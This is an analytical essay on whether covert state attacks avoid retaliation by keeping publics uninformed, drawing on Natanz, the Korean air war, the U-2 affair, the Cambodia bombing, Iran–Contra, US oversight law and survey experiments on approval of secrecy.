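# Secrecy, Public Pressure and Restraint: Whether Covert Attacks Avoid Retaliation by Keeping Publics Out

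## What covert means, and how public pressure is supposed to drive retaliation

A covert attack is a hostile act by one state against another in which the attacker plans to hide its role. Governments have used covert attacks to sabotage installations, kill scientists and fight air battles, and the targeted government has often worked out who was responsible. One explanation for the secrecy is that it can still help avoid retaliation by keeping the public uninformed. People who have not heard of an attack, or do not know whom to blame, cannot call for revenge, so leaders who do know can choose not to retaliate.

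Iran's uranium enrichment complex at Natanz has been attacked both covertly and openly. On 2 July 2020 an explosion hit a building there where Iran made advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Some estimates put the setback to centrifuge production at two years, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. No state claimed the explosion. A day later Iran's top security body announced that it had established the cause and would release it "at the proper time", according to AFP's *Iran says identifies cause of nuclear 'accident'* (2020). Press reports pointed to Israel, whose foreign minister reportedly said that his country's actions in Iran were better left unsaid. Iran fired no missiles at Israel that summer. In late August Iran's atomic energy organisation confirmed sabotage but still named nobody, according to Argus Media's *Iran says Natanz fire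 was caused by ‘sabotage’* (2020).

Israeli aircraft struck Natanz on 13 June 2025, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly announced the attack, according to the American broadcaster OPB's *Israel attacks Iran’s nuclear and missile sites, prompting retaliation from Tehran* (2025). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, vowed revenge in a recorded message. Iran launched more than 100 drones and then scores of ballistic missiles the same day, according to Gambrell, Federman and Frankel's *Israel hit by retaliatory strikes* (2025). A wider war came in 2026. Contributors to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) had expected the June 2025 pause to be a prelude to it.

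Both attacks hit the same site, but they are only loosely comparable. In 2025 about 200 aircraft hit about 100 targets. They killed three of Iran's top commanders as well as scientists, and Iran put the total number of dead at 78. Iran's leaders might well have retaliated with missiles even if no one had claimed the attack. The two cases show what the claim about publics is meant to explain, but they cannot settle whether it is true.

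### Covert, acknowledged, nominally covert

American law supplies the usual wording. Covert action, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* gives the statute, is activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The phrase contains two tests. A role is apparent when the evidence open to outsiders gives it away, and acknowledged when the government owns up to it. The definition also turns on intention, so an operation that newspapers expose the next morning was still a covert one. (Clandestine is a different word for a different thing: it describes a method of working that hides the operation itself, whoever its sponsor is.)

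An acknowledged attack is one for which the attacker publicly takes responsibility, as Netanyahu did. A nominally covert attack falls between an acknowledged attack and a truly concealed one. The attacker denies it or will not acknowledge it, although public evidence shows who did it. Russia's use of soldiers in eastern Ukraine is the standard example. In 2010 South Korea accused North Korea of torpedoing one of its warships, and North Korea denied it. *The limits of plausible deniability in Ukraine and beyond*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, uses the term "unclaimed coercion" for both denied attacks and attacks that nobody claims. The Natanz explosion of 2020 is a borderline case, because suspicion fell strongly on one party but no proof was made public.

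Covert operations may rarely be well concealed. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), two historians of intelligence, argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019), by Christopher Preble, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, reviews a dataset of American regime-change operations between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them covert, and reports that most of the covert ones did not stay secret. Cheap satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators have made exposure more common since. If secrecy restrains retaliation, it must often do so even when it is incomplete.

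Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. It can be private, as when an intelligence service reports to a cabinet, or public, as when a minister names the culprit, and decades can separate the two. Escalation is a move to a more intense, wider or more visible form of conflict, so a government that answers hidden sabotage with an announced strike of the same size has escalated. A kinetic attack uses physical force, unlike a cyberattack such as Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme in 2010.

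### Secret from whom

A secret can be known to some audiences and hidden from others. At least four audiences matter: the target's leaders, the target's public, the attacker's own public and legislature, and third states. During the Korean War, American intelligence concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, with Soviet pilots flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Both governments kept this from their publics, the American government until documents were released half a century later, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019).

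| Attack | Target's leaders | Target's public | Attacker's public and legislature | Third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pilots over Korea, 1950–53 | Knew | Did not know for decades | Did not know | China, the Soviet Union's ally, knew |
| Natanz, July 2020 | Said within a day that they knew the cause | Heard of an explosion, later of sabotage, never of an official culprit that summer | Had press reports and a minister's hint | Had the same press reports |
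| Natanz, June 2025 | Knew | Knew | Knew; Israel's opposition leader backed the strike | Knew; states in the region condemned it |

Even the table's columns are too coarse, because a legislature can divide into a few members who know about a covert action and a majority who do not. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees oversee covert action, and the duty to inform Congress grew out of press disclosures of abuses in the 1970s, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A president who has retaliated in secret can also use a closed briefing to show hawkish legislators that he is doing more than he appears to be.

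Third states may care less about knowing who carried out an attack than about whether the attacker admits it. Winter-Levy relays the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law forms. An ally that would have to take a position on an admitted attack can overlook a denied one. In June 2025, after a strike that the attacker acknowledged, Iran asked for an emergency meeting of the United Nations Security Council and got it the same day.

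### Two halves of one claim

The claim that secrecy works by keeping publics out joins two ideas about two different publics.

One half of the argument concerns the state that suffers the attack. Its leaders may think retaliation unwise but still expect restraint to hurt them at the next election, within their party or through street protests. This expected political damage is the pressure to retaliate. If the public does not know what happened, the expected damage is smaller, and leaders can weigh a response on its merits. *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) is the best-known statement of this idea.

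For the state that strikes, an open attack requires a public case and, in a democracy, perhaps a vote. Opponents can ask what it will achieve and what happens if the enemy hits back. Leaders who act in secret avoid all this. In Joseph and Malis's (2026) formal model, a government can reach its goal by a public action, which its audience sees, or by a secret one, which the audience detects only with some probability. The audience objects more to the secret means and wants to prevent their use, so the government tries to reach its goal while keeping its deniability. Its best choice depends on how likely detection is.

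The two halves seem to assume opposite publics, eager for force in one country and reluctant in the other. John Schuessler, a political scientist who has written on how presidents deceive voters, raised a version of this puzzle in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). He answered partly that publics may be too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish once war has begun. The puzzle is also smaller than it seems because people whose country has just been hit are in a different position from people whose government asks them to support hitting first. But an attacker's public may be more warlike than its leaders, in which case secrecy at home protects a limited operation from calls to enlarge it.

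Secrecy also carries risks for the leaders who use it. Jessica Weeks, another participant in the same roundtable, points out that a democratic leader who acts in secret can look passive in response to a threat, and that if the action leaks, the leader can appear to have evaded the constitution. She thinks both risks are much smaller for autocrats.

### The four links

For an attack to produce retaliation through public opinion, the public must first learn of the attack, then blame someone, then demand force against whoever it blames, and then its leaders must act on that demand. Different kinds of secrecy break this chain of public pressure at different steps.

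If an attack is kept secret, the public cannot demand retaliation for it. During the Korean air war, Americans could not be angry about Soviet pilots they had never heard of. An explosion at a known site is harder to conceal, but the public may still not know whom to blame. In July 2020, Iranians knew that something had blown up at Natanz, but their government declined to say who was behind it. When an attack is only nominally covert, people mostly know both what happened and who did it. Denial may still sow some doubt or make the attack feel less like a public dare, and either would weaken the demand for force. That is much less protection than secrecy gives, and experiments are needed to test whether it protects at all.

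How much public anger influences a government depends on its institutions, its rivals and how close the next election is. Secrecy does not directly change this influence, but a leader who has never publicly blamed anyone has made no threat to carry out, and so avoids what political scientists call an audience cost, the domestic penalty for threatening in public and then backing down.

All four links have to hold, so the value of cutting one depends on the strength of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 0.9 that the public learns of an attack, 0.9 that it then blames the right state, 0.8 that it then demands force, and 0.5 that the demand moves the government. The chance that all four links hold is about 0.32. If secrecy lowers the chance of blame to 0.3, the overall chance falls to about 0.11, which is a large gain for the attacker. If the public is tired of war and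 the chance of its demanding force is only 0.1, the overall chance is about 0.04 without secrecy and 0.01 with it. Secrecy then gains the attacker almost nothing, because there was little public pressure to reduce.

The attacker also has limited control over whether an attack stays secret, because the target's leaders usually know who was responsible and can tell their public whenever they like. In the Korean War, Washington kept Moscow's covert involvement secret. Tehran did not publicly name who caused the Natanz explosion, though it is unclear how much it knew. Often, a covert attack stays secret because the target's leaders chose not to reveal it, and that choice is a sign that they did not want to retaliate.

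### Where the halves pull apart

Secrecy may restrain a target's response to an attack while also removing a restraint on the attacker. If it does both, each attack is less dangerous but attacks are more frequent.

Secrecy may make retaliation less likely after each attack but also lead to more attacks, and which effect is larger is an empirical question. Suppose a state would launch ten open attacks over some period and half would draw retaliation, making five retaliations. If secrecy cuts the chance of retaliation to a quarter but doubles the number of attacks, there are still five retaliations, and the targets suffer twice the damage. The two effects are also linked, because an attacker who expects no reply has one less reason to hold back. Counting only responses per attack would make secrecy look successful in this example, even though total retaliation is unchanged and the damage has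 doubled.

Preble makes the point about the attacker's public, arguing that concealment "virtually ensures that such meddling will continue". He notes that more than 60 percent of the covert regime-change operations in the dataset he reviewed failed. Open debate might plausibly have stopped some of them, though legislatures have also voted for wars that went badly. Weeks raises the opposite concern, that if exposure hurts democratic leaders enough, the fear of it should make them use covert means less.

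### What would count as evidence

Good evidence for the argument about the target state would separate what leaders know from what the public knows. The best cases are attacks that leaders learned of early and the public learned of late. If public pressure drives retaliation, calls for force, and then government action, should rise after the disclosure, even though leaders have learned nothing new. Private records also help, especially notes in which officials say they are hiding an attack because they fear what voters or newspapers would make them do. Survey experiments can test the middle links in the argument by describing the same attack to everyone but identifying the attacker only to some.

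Several findings would count against the claim that covert attacks avoid retaliation by keeping publics out. One is that a public learns who was behind an attack and still does not press for retaliation. Preble notes that the Bush administration at first concealed Iran's role in the insurgency in Iraq, reversed course in 2007, and met no groundswell for escalation, although Iran's help had contributed to the deaths of hundreds of American troops or more. This is one episode, in a country already tired of the Iraq war and distrustful of official intelligence, but the claim has to hold up in cases like it. Restraint that lasts after full exposure would also count against the claim, because something other than public ignorance would have to explain it. For instance, an attacker may use secrecy to signal to the target's leaders that it means to keep the fight small, and that signal doesn't depend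 on what the public knows. Proof that the loudest calls for force come from officials and legislators who knew all along would also weaken the claim.

The part of the argument about attackers needs evidence that leaders chose secrecy to avoid a debate they expected to lose, or at least to find politically damaging. It is weaker where leaders hide operations that their publics would have supported, and where rulers hide operations despite having no hostile legislature to evade, as Hitler and Brezhnev did when they intervened covertly in foreign wars.

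The surviving record is biased. Dan Reiter, the third reviewer in the roundtable, warned that states which want secrecy during an operation often want it afterwards too, and that the evidence is probably thinner for recent operations, small ones and those of authoritarian governments. An attack that the attacker hid and the target chose never to mention would be the clearest success for the theory, but it may appear in no dataset. Attackers also choose when to use covert means. If they prefer them against targets that were unlikely to retaliate anyway, a low rate of retaliation after covert attacks will make secrecy look more effective than it is, and collecting more cases will not remove that bias.

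## Cold War leaders keep clashes from their publics, 1948–1962

### A rule of denial

On 18 June 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the American president on defence and foreign policy, circulated directive NSC 10/2. It set up an office for covert operations inside the CIA and defined what made an operation covert. Planners had to ensure that American responsibility was "not evident to unauthorized persons" and that, if an operation were uncovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" (CIA 1994). The previous directive covered only psychological operations, according to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*. The new one also covered economic warfare, sabotage and support for underground resistance movements.

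"Unauthorized persons" covers Soviet intelligence officers, allied ministers, American reporters and most of Congress, and the council did not say which of them worried it most. The council said the United States needed covert means because the Soviet Union was using them to "discredit and defeat" American aims. The directive does not mention a foreign public that might demand revenge or an American public that might demand a war.

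The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the CIA in 1975, concluded in *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* that the doctrine of denial had begun as protection for the United States and its operatives. Officials had then expanded it to mask decisions by the president and his senior staff. The committees that approved operations served as "circuit breakers" that kept the subject out of the Oval Office, and subordinates told their superiors less than the whole story so that the superiors could deny it. Cormac and Aldrich quote Gregory Treverton, who worked for the investigation, as saying that the government should be able to argue that it, "and failing that, at least the President", had not been involved. Denying the president's involvement matters only once everybody knows which country was responsible. The question of which person to blame then remains,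 and it decided the U-2 affair in 1960.

The CIA did not always want to hide its role from a target's leaders. Frank Wisner, who ran its covert operations, explained a campaign in Indonesia as a way of holding President Sukarno's "feet to the fire", which could work only if Sukarno could guess who was behind it. Cormac and Aldrich also note that archives of the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations. If denial had any effect in those cases, it must have been on other audiences.

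The council's directive excluded "armed conflict by recognized military forces" from its definition of covert operations. Less than three years later, the American and Soviet air forces were fighting each other, and both governments hid it.

### The air war over Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American troops went in under a United Nations flag. Officials in Washington expected Moscow to be slow to send forces. John Davies of the State Department wrote that the Kremlin surely understood that it was "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy", a remark Preble takes from Carson's archival research. Davies expected Soviet leaders to hold back because they feared what American voters might make their president do.

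Stalin sent Soviet pilots to fight in the Korean War in disguise. American pilots first met the MiG-15, a Soviet jet that outclassed most of their fighters, in November 1950. *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that the Soviet regiments, each with 35 to 40 aircraft, flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria. Schuessler, in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, cites an estimate that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles during the war, and writes that they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. Soviet records credit them with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft, far more than the United States counted as lost in air combat.

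The aircraft carried North Korean markings. According to a book review in The Washington Times (2003), the Soviet pilots put on Chinese uniforms and received Chinese pseudonyms when they reached China. Their commanders ordered them to speak only Chinese over the radio, using a memorised list of words. Preble repeats one veteran's recollection that this worked until the first real fight, when the men forgot the Chinese commands and most of their Russian except the swear words.

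American pilots heard Russian voices over the radio, and the CIA had suspected for a while that Soviet pilots were flying at least some of the enemy planes. It reported what it called the first acceptable evidence on 30 March 1951. Its daily report (CIA, 1951) passed on "positive indication" from Air Force listeners, who had intercepted urgent conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and ground radar stations in Korea. By December, CIA analysts mentioned in passing that Soviet air personnel had "long been actively engaged" from Manchuria. Winter-Levy quotes intelligence memos from that winter that described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union.

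Washington published none of it. Paul Nitze, who directed the State Department's policy planning, worried at the time that hawkish voices at home would push the United States into further military operations in Korea against its own strategic interest. Decades later he told the historian Jon Halliday that if the government had publicised the facts, the public would have expected it to do something about them, and that officials did not want the war to spread. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian of the Soviet role in the war, told American RadioWorks that Truman "conspired in this fiction" of Chinese pilots to avoid an outcry at home.

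This is good evidence that officials expected pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure would have come. The Washington Times reviewer thought that much of the public would "surely" have demanded all-out war, but he cited no document to support this. Preble doubts this claim. He points out that the same officials had concluded only months before the invasion that Korea was not worth a war, and he thinks their intervention stirred up the hawkish mood they then had to manage.

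The closest thing to a test of whether an angry public could force escalation came by accident. On 11 April 1951, twelve days after the CIA reported its evidence of Soviet pilots, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly pressed for a wider war against China. Crowds lined the streets when MacArthur came home, and about two in three Americans told Gallup they disapproved of the dismissal. So Nitze had reason to fear a hawkish public. MacArthur's supporters in Congress would probably have used news of Soviet airmen killing Americans to press for escalation. But Truman did not give way to public anger and widen the war, at least that spring. His popularity fell sharply, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended him in Senate hearings, and American aircraft still did not bomb Manchuria.

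Officials also had reasons for silence that had nothing to do with voters. The best evidence came from intercepted radio traffic, and publishing it would have shown Moscow how well the Americans could listen. Another reason involved Congress. Preble quotes a State Department memo that advised keeping the government "free to take limited military action against Soviet forces" without a formal declaration of war. The memo's author wanted to preserve the executive's freedom to fight Soviet troops, rather than to protect the peace from people who might push for war.

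The Korean papers show that leaders kept the clashes from the public, and that the head of policy planning feared the public would demand force and Truman would give in. Both outcomes are inferences, though, and Truman's handling of MacArthur is some evidence that he would have resisted.

There is less evidence on the Soviet side. According to Weathersby, Stalin tried to hand the air war over to Chinese and North Korean pilots as fast as he could train them, but it took longer than he liked. This suggests he wanted his own forces out of a fight with the Americans, though it is unclear whether he was thinking of public opinion in the United States or its bombers.

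### The U-2 and the offer that Eisenhower refused

In July 1956 the CIA began photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft flying at about 70,000 feet. The flights were espionage, which NSC 10/2 excluded from its definition of covert operations. They were hostile intrusions, though not attacks, and the CIA prepared a false story in case something went wrong. Soviet radar tracked the flights from the start. Moscow protested in diplomatic notes but did not campaign publicly against them, presumably because that would have meant admitting that Soviet air defences could not reach the planes. For nearly four years the leaders on both sides knew about the flights and kept fairly quiet, much as they had in Korea. The secrecy failed in May 1960 because the Soviets captured an American pilot alive.

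On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's plane near Sverdlovsk, deep inside Russia, two weeks before American, Soviet, British and French leaders were to meet in Paris to discuss Berlin and disarmament. The American cover story, released at once, was that a weather research plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down an American aircraft, but did not mention that they had captured the pilot. The State Department then declared that there had been no deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace and never had been. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed, and that the Soviets had recovered film from the wreck.

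Khrushchev offered a way out by saying he was quite willing to grant that Eisenhower had known nothing about the U-2 flight. For a few hours Washington accepted it, stating that a flight had probably occurred but that the authorities there had not authorised it. This was Treverton's fallback, in which the country's role is exposed but the president's can still be denied. But it obliged Eisenhower to pretend that subordinates had sent a spy plane across the Soviet Union on the eve of a summit without his permission, and critics at home were already asking who was running the government. On 9 May the secretary of state, Christian Herter, admitted that the president had approved the programme. On 11 May Eisenhower defended it himself, calling espionage a distasteful but vital necessity.

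In Paris on 16 May Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, end them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had already stopped them but refused to apologise. Khrushchev withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union, and the summit broke up the next day.

Public opinion is the weakest explanation for Khrushchev's actions. Soviet citizens learned of the flight because he told them. The state ran the newspapers that expressed outrage, and it displayed the wreckage in a Moscow park. The public's anger, however sincere, began after the leadership had decided to publicise the affair. If Khrushchev had feared public pressure, he could have imprisoned Powers in secret.

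Pressure on Khrushchev more likely came from rivals than from the public. He had staked a good deal on his relationship with Eisenhower, whom he visited in 1959 and then praised to Soviet audiences. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the armed forces, which few officers welcomed, and the Chinese leadership was accusing him of softness towards the West. In 1969, in retirement, he told a visiting American doctor, A. McGhee Harvey, that he was never again in full control after the U-2 came down, because those who believed only in military strength now had their proof. This is direct testimony on the fourth link, though the pressure he described came from colleagues rather than voters. However, he had been deposed and had reason to blame those colleagues for how things turned out.

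Another explanation is that Khrushchev felt insulted. He claimed in his memoirs that he could have kept improving relations so long as Eisenhower stayed dissociated from the U-2 flight. Eisenhower's admission turned a quarrel with the CIA into one between the two men, and it made Khrushchev look foolish for having vouched for him. William Taubman's biography *Khrushchev* (2003) gives his temperament great weight, and describes a leader who stiffened his own terms shortly before Paris while his colleagues went along. If that is right, they were approving a hard line more than imposing one. The insult is hard to separate from pressure from rivals, since an insult hurts more when colleagues can use it against you. In both explanations, the acknowledgement did the damage. Khrushchev had known about the flights for years, and about this one for ten days, while still planning to go to Paris.

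Khrushchev threatened the countries whose bases the U-2 had used and wrecked a summit, but he did not attack a base. On his way home he stopped in East Berlin and announced that he would leave the Berlin question alone until another summit could meet. The U-2 affair therefore offers little evidence that acknowledgement leads to force, though it is decent evidence that acknowledgement makes it harder to carry on as before.

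Events a year later lend some support to Eisenhower's fear of looking like a bystander in his own government. In April 1961 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and failed within days. Washington's denials collapsed and John F. Kennedy took responsibility in public. Cormac and Aldrich recount that his approval rating rose to 82 per cent, which astounded him. They attribute the rise to his having looked ready to act.

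### A concession kept secret, 1962

A U-2 also photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba, in October 1962. The two governments then hid a concession. Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly asked the United States to remove its fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return. Most of Kennedy's advisers objected that this would look like selling out an ally. Kennedy was less sure, and said on the tape of that day's meeting that to any "rational man" it would look like a very fair trade.

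That evening a group of fewer than ten, without the vice president, agreed on what to do. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiter missiles would be gone in four or five months, but that the United States could not make this part of any public settlement. The next day Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing his missiles. The only public concession he received was an American promise not to invade Cuba.

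A cable from Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, is the best document on why the Turkish missile deal was kept secret. On 29 October he brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the deal in writing, and Kennedy returned it the next day. According to the cable, Kennedy said that such letters tended to surface and that this one could do irreparable harm to his political career. Congressional elections were a week away, but by Dobrynin's account Kennedy was thinking further ahead. In January 1963 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, assured senators that the removal of the Jupiter missiles had no connection with Cuba. The deal stayed secret until McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, disclosed it in *Danger and Survival* (1988).

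The cable shows how a politician expected voters to react if they found out, and it is more personal evidence than anything in the Korean papers. Whether voters would have punished the Kennedys is again an inference, and the president's remark about a fair trade suggests that he thought the bargain was defensible. The group was also hiding the bargain from Turkey and the other NATO allies, who might have concluded that Washington would trade away their defences to save itself. The advisers had raised that objection all day.

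Secrecy also shifted the settlement's political damage from Kennedy to Khrushchev. Because Khrushchev did not reveal Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, he appeared to the world and to his own generals to have backed down for very little. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, their grievances included Cuba, although the most senior of them had known about the promise since Dobrynin's report came in.

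## The attacker's own legislature, press and voters, from 1969 to today

Seven years after the Kennedys hid a concession from American voters, Richard Nixon hid a bombing campaign from them. North Vietnamese troops were attacking South Vietnam from bases in eastern Cambodia, a neutral country. On 18 March 1969, two months after taking office, Nixon sent B-52 bombers against those bases. By the end of May 1970 they had flown more than 3,600 sorties there and dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs.

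### Cambodia

The Air Force falsified its classified records. Briefing officers told most of the airmen that their targets were in South Vietnam. Radar controllers on the ground guided the planes to Cambodia and afterwards filed reports that placed the strikes in South Vietnam. A handful of senior members of Congress, all supporters of the war, knew that the strikes were in Cambodia.

In his memoirs, Nixon gave two reasons for keeping the bombing of Cambodia secret. The first was that an American announcement would have obliged Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler, to protest. Sihanouk had told an American envoy in 1968 that he would not object if American forces pursued Vietnamese communists into uninhabited parts of his country, though historians still dispute whether this amounted to consent to fourteen months of bombing. The second was that Nixon did not want to provoke the antiwar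 movement so early in his presidency. North Vietnam also had a reason to keep quiet, since it denied having troops in Cambodia.

The secret lasted seven weeks, until William Beecher reported the raids on the front page of The New York Times on 9 May 1969. Sihanouk told journalists a few days later that he knew of them only from the American press, and that he would protest if Cambodians died. Few newspapers followed the story up, Congress did not investigate, and the antiwar movement did not hold street protests over it. The strongest reaction came from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who telephoned the director of the FBI on the day the story appeared to ask him to find the source of the leak. The FBI eventually tapped the telephones of seventeen officials and journalists.

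Americans may not have minded the bombing much, but Beecher's report was a single story, which the government did not confirm and no prominent politician took up. Events a year later suggest that Nixon had been right to worry. On 30 April 1970 he announced on television that American ground troops were entering Cambodia to attack the same bases. Protests closed hundreds of campuses, National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio, and in June the Senate voted 58 to 37 to cut off money for American operations in Cambodia. Sending in ground troops from a conscript army is more provocative than bombing, so the comparison overstates the backlash that an honest announcement in 1969 would have caused.

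By then Sihanouk no longer needed protecting, because his own government had deposed him in March 1970. The administration hid the earlier raids for three more years, and Nixon claimed in his April speech that the United States had respected Cambodia's neutrality. This suggests that the motive was domestic, or at least that the administration feared admitting its first lies.

In 1973 Hal Knight, a former Air Force major who had destroyed records at one of the radar sites, wrote to a senator, and the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings. The following summer, the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against making the secret bombing of Cambodia a ground for impeaching the president, despite proof that officers had lied to Congress on his behalf. The committee did vote to impeach him on other grounds.

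### What a president has to disclose

Congress responded to the disclosures of the 1970s by writing rules about covert action. Almost none of these rules require a president to tell the public anything. They require him to tell some legislators, and other rules forbid those legislators to pass the information on.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes–Ryan Amendment, 1974 | The president must find that each CIA covert operation is important to national security, and must report its description and scope in a timely fashion | Six congressional committees at first, later eight |
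| Intelligence Oversight Act, 1980 | The executive must report significant intelligence activities, including planned covert operations | The two intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary cases |
| Boland amendments, 1982–84 | No new disclosure; they limited and then banned spending on Nicaraguan rebels | Nobody |
| Intelligence Authorization Act, 1991 | The president must sign a written finding before an operation, or within 48 hours in an emergency, naming every American agency that takes part | The same committees or the same eight leaders, with reasons if only the eight are told |
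| Defence authorisation act, 2018 | No presidential finding for clandestine military cyber operations; the defence secretary notifies Congress of sensitive ones within 48 hours | The committees that oversee the armed forces |

A finding is the president's formal decision that an operation is necessary. It ended, at least on paper, the old excuse that subordinates had acted without him. The eight leaders are the heads of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees, so about half of them normally belong to the party opposing the president. They are told of the operation but cannot denounce it publicly, and they usually cannot discuss it with their staff. They can object privately or use the budget to oppose it, but none of these laws gives them a veto.

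The 1991 act also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Congress was trying to separate secrecy aimed at foreigners from secrecy aimed at Americans, but that distinction is difficult to enforce because the same secrecy hides an operation from both.

In 2018 Congress loosened its control over clandestine military cyber operations. The 2018 act defines them in nearly the same words that the 1991 act uses for covert action, but classes them as traditional military activity, which the 1991 act exempts. The armed forces can therefore carry out a cyber operation without the presidential signature that the CIA would need for the same operation. Legislators accepted less notice of these operations so that the military could respond faster to foreign hackers.

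### Iran–Contra

Ronald Reagan's administration backed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 for an amendment by Edward Boland, chair of its intelligence committee, that barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The CIA kept supporting the Contras on the grounds that its purpose was different. Early in 1984 it mined Nicaragua's harbours, infuriating senators who thought the agency had barely mentioned this to them. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. That October Congress banned military aid to the Contras by any agency involved in intelligence.

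National Security Council staff led by Oliver North, a Marine officer, then paid for the war without Congress. They raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and added profits from secret sales of American weapons to Iran. In January 1986, Reagan had signed a finding that authorized the arms sales and directed the CIA not to tell Congress about them. A Lebanese magazine exposed the sales that November. In polls by The New York Times and CBS News, Reagan's approval fell from 67 to 46 per cent within a month.

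Officials had gone to great lengths to evade Congress after it voted against them, and some stood trial for it. This is much stronger evidence that leaders use secrecy to avoid opponents at home than the Cambodia case, in which Nixon never asked Congress and so was never refused. It is harder to say what angered voters. Reagan had promised never to bargain with terrorists, then sold missiles to a government that sponsored hostage-takers. People could object to that without caring who had known about it, and the polls don't measure anger at the sale separately from anger at the secrecy.

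### How much do voters mind secrecy?

Covert action looks unpopular in ordinary polls. In a 2012 poll, more Americans favoured open military action to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon than favoured covert action. But respondents who say they dislike covert action may simply expect it to fail or to involve ugly methods.

In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick tried to isolate the effect of secrecy on public approval with three survey experiments in November 2018, each on 1,000 American adults. Every respondent read about two imaginary crises, a repressive dictator and a civil war that threatened to spread. In each, the United States helped rebels or sent a small military force. The government told the American public about the operation in one crisis and kept it completely secret in the other. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 7 (strongly approve),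 then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points before respondents knew the result and by 0.16 afterwards. Success raised approval by 1.20. The second experiment produced similar figures. Some of its respondents also read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed intervening. This alone lowered approval, but Myrick found no evidence that it made people angrier about the secrecy. In the first experiment, people objected less to hiding military force than to hiding money and weapons, although Myrick had expected them to object to it most. This pattern did not hold consistently.

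Her estimates from the first experiment put average approval at about 3.2 for an open failure, 4.2 for a secret success and 4.4 for an open success. By these estimates, even a president who was certain of being found out could expect the same approval from acting secretly as from acting openly if secrecy raised the chance of success by about 15 percentage points. That is a modest increase if secrecy really helps, but the failure rate in the record that Preble reviewed gives some reason to doubt that presidents often achieve it.

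The third experiment comes closest to the case of a leader who hides an attack only to avoid a debate. Respondents read that military experts had agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome, but that the government kept the operation secret anyway. Approval fell by 0.89 before they learned the result and by 0.55 after. So Americans object noticeably more when secrecy serves only to keep them ignorant, although success still affected their approval about twice as much.

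The effect of secrecy was even smaller when Myrick repeated the first experiment on another 1,000 people, telling them everything at once and asking them only once. This avoided the risk that asking people both before and after they learned the result might make them dwell on it.

These experiments leave out much of what happens in a real scandal. No American dies in the scenarios, no opposition politician accuses the president of lying, and the president belongs to no party. Myrick expects people to forgive secrecy in a president from their own party but not in one from the other. Her respondents cared most about whether the operation succeeded, but real voters do not always punish failure. Kennedy's approval rose after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that leaders hide operations because voters would punish the secrecy. If voters punish anything,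 it is mostly failure, which a government cannot always conceal.

The target might matter more than the secrecy. Political scientists have long observed that democracies rarely if ever fight wars against each other, and some attribute this to liberal values that voters share. Yet the United States secretly helped to overthrow elected governments in Guatemala, Chile and elsewhere. Defenders of this explanation reply that leaders acted covertly because their publics would never have accepted such actions. Downes and Lilley (2010) point out in *Overt Peace, Covert War?* that there are several theories of the democratic peace to test.

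Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023), in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, tested the defenders' assumption in a survey experiment and found people more favourable to covert intervention against democracies than the theory assumes. Even respondents who valued transparency most weighed it against what they thought a covert operation could achieve. Carnegie and colleagues suggest that leaders may choose covert means against democracies partly because they expect, correctly, more public support if the operation comes to light. On this account, leaders use secrecy to prepare for the public's reaction to exposure as well as to keep the public from finding out.

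That may help explain why presidents sometimes publicise covert action. In October 2025 Donald Trump told reporters that he had authorised CIA operations in Venezuela.

### A success that nobody can explain

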